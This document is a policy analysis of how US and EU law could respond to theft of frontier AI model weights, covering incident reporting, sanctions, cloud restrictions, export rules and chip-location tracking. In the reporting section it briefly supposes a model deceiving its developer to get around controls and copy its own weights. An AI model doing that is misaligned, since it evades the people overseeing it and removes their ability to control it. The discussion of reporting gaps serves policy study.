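California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition.

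A developer that discovers that a thief has copied its best model therefore has no duty to tell either state until someone is hurt. Most other incidents on the list also involve harm that has already happened. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model did this to copy its own weights, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

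New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which included theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the broader version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced those changes as an amendment in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with New York's 72 hours, which start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident",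 so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not seem to trigger them, however dangerous the model is.

The state offices can review reports and pass them to other agencies. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets its office order anyone to stop running a stolen model. A cloud company that finds a stolen model on its machines does not have to report it under these laws unless it is also the developer, although both offices must accept reports from the public.

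The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to covering theft itself. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the EU's AI Act, but it could argue that a theft doesn't count as serious under the Act until it causes harm such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure.

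Even five days is slow for containment when a thief may need only hours to copy a model. A duty to report the theft of a powerful model within 24 hours, even if no one has been hurt, would give governments a chance to warn cloud companies while the thief is still looking for somewhere to run the model.

### Restricting the lawful developer

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

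This power is designed for dangerous models offered by their own developers. If a thief copied a French company's weights and ran them in another country, an order to the company would take the official version offline but leave the thief's copy running. The company and its customers would suffer most. The order might still make sense if the thief could study the stolen weights to find attacks that also work on the official version.

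A thief who offered the model to people in the EU might also count as a provider, especially if they modified it. But the Commission would have to identify the thief, and a fine may not deter someone who has already committed a crime to get the weights.

American lawmakers are considering a similar power over developers. Under a draft of the FRONTIER Act published in November 2026, independent assessors would examine the controls of the companies that spend the most on AI. If a company failed to fix a persistent problem, the Commerce Department could, after notice and a hearing, order it to act (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Such an order could force a developer to improve its security before a theft, but it would be no more useful than Article 93 against someone who already has a copy.

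### Restricting cloud accounts

A thief without suitable hardware has to rent it. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, authorises the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies refuse or limit certain foreign customers' accounts. The department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes two such measures. The department could restrict customers from a country where many people use or resell American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. It could also restrict a particular foreign person who has established a "pattern of conduct" of this kind, though a first theft might not qualify.

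Under the order, Commerce cannot use either measure until 180 days after it issues final rules on identifying customers, and so far it has only proposed them. The January 2024 proposal would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

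Some commenters doubted the plan would work because skilled criminals can get around identity checks, though even false details can help investigators link accounts. A more serious gap is that running a stolen model would not trigger a report. The proposal would have cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with dangerous hacking abilities, but a thief with finished weights doesn't need to train anything. The reporting requirement also relied on a second executive order, 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

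Commerce went further in an export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also applies when a data centre starts doing this with chips it already has, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

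The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A stolen model of one terabyte would fit in the memory of 16 such chips, about 2 per cent of the threshold, so a thief could run it and stay well below the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large clusters and would be a poor emergency measure against a thief.

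The same rule abolished the export category for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, although stealing weights is still a crime. The category had existed since January 2025, but within months the government announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that created it.

### Blocking a named party

Sanctions can work much faster. During a declared national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Blocked property is frozen but still belongs to its owner. Under an order first issued in 2015, the Treasury can use this power against foreign hackers, including some who steal trade secrets. Once the Treasury names someone, American companies generally cannot deal with them, so a cloud provider has to stop serving them.

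The Treasury still has to identify a thief before it can impose sanctions, and a sanctioned thief can open an account under another name. Diplomatic concerns and doubts about the evidence can also delay sanctions. The government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding nearly three years after Google discovered his uploads.

The act also allows the Treasury to block property "during the pendency of an investigation". In 2006, the Treasury used this power to freeze the property of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of funding Hamas. More than three years into the freeze, a federal judge ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) that it was a seizure that required probable cause, and that the Treasury had not given the charity adequate notice of its reasons or a meaningful chance to answer them. A foreign thief with no ties to the United States would have much weaker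 constitutional protection, but an American company whose account was frozen alongside the thief's could make the same argument.

The Commerce Department has a closer equivalent to a temporary restraining order, called a temporary denial order. The department can issue one without hearing from the other side if it needs to prevent an imminent violation of export controls. The order bars the named person from dealing in goods, software and technology subject to those controls. It is less clear that the order would stop someone from using a cloud account, because renting computing power is not necessarily an export.

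| Power | Notice beforehand | How to contest it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act restriction on a model | Normally at least 10 working days to respond, less if urgent | The EU's General Court, which can suspend the measure | When the Commission lifts it or the court annuls it |
| Cloud restriction under Order 13984 | An investigation first; other details depend on the unfinished rules | Probably a federal court | Depends on the unfinished rules |
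| Sanctions | None | A petition to the Treasury or a lawsuit, with judges giving the government much leeway | No fixed date |
| Export licence requirement | A published rule or a letter to the company | For a decision about one company, an appeal to a senior Commerce official within 45 days; very limited court review | No fixed date |
| Temporary denial order | None required | An administrative law judge, then a senior Commerce official | After up to 180 days, unless renewed |

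### What a cloud provider can see

An order to cut off a stolen model does little if the cloud provider cannot tell which customer is running it. The provider can see who pays for an account, where they log in from, which machines they rent, how heavily they use them, and how much data they store and transfer. But in those records, a customer who uploads a terabyte and keeps 16 chips busy running a stolen model looks much like a company running a large open-weight model.

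To learn more, the provider has to inspect the files or the machine's memory. It can usually do this on an ordinary rented machine unless the customer has encrypted the disk with a key the provider lacks. Confidential computing would block this access, so a thief could hide a stolen copy with the same technology that developers use to protect their weights.

The US Stored Communications Act does not prohibit a provider from accessing data stored on its own service, but large cloud companies usually promise in their contracts not to open customers' files except to run the service or obey the law. The act also limits what providers can disclose. A provider can disclose the contents of files to protect its own rights or property, or to the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Neither exception clearly allows it to give a customer's files to a developer that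 suspects theft.

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what customers store. In the US, an agency would normally need a warrant to tell a provider to search an account.

The least intrusive approach is hash matching, which is also used to find leaked files on public sites. If a stored file matches, the provider can suspend access to it under its own terms and preserve the evidence for a warrant. An altered or encrypted file won't match, so investigators then need another lead, such as a payment record or a tip.

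### Locating chips

A thief who owns the hardware doesn't depend on a cloud provider. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the US government more information about where such hardware is, but no way to switch it off.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip as permitted methods. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

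One signal-based method measures delay. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Someone could still fool the check by extracting the chip's key and using it on a computer near the server.

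A location check does not show what a chip is running. A chip running a stolen model in an approved data centre would pass, so the bill would mainly help against thieves who use smuggled chips.

The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act expressly does not require remote disabling. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In November 2026, Infobae still described the bill as a way to locate chips, not disable them.

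A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it and two related measures in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the Match Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. The House has also passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which may matter more after a theft because it would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to the chips.

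Supporters of location checks argue that export controls do little if nobody knows where the chips go. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) calls the bill a practical way to close that gap. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

Nvidia calls diversion a "drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. It also opposes backdoors and kill switches. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the industry also argues mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors.

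The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia's objection to kill switches is stronger, since anyone who broke into such a system might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

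Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with each chip verifying its licence before connecting. Depending on the design, this could let a government stop a thief's own hardware, if it could identify the thief's chips. The government could also shut down a lawful business by mistake, so the bill would need to give owners advance notice where possible and a way to restore a wrongly refused licence within hours.
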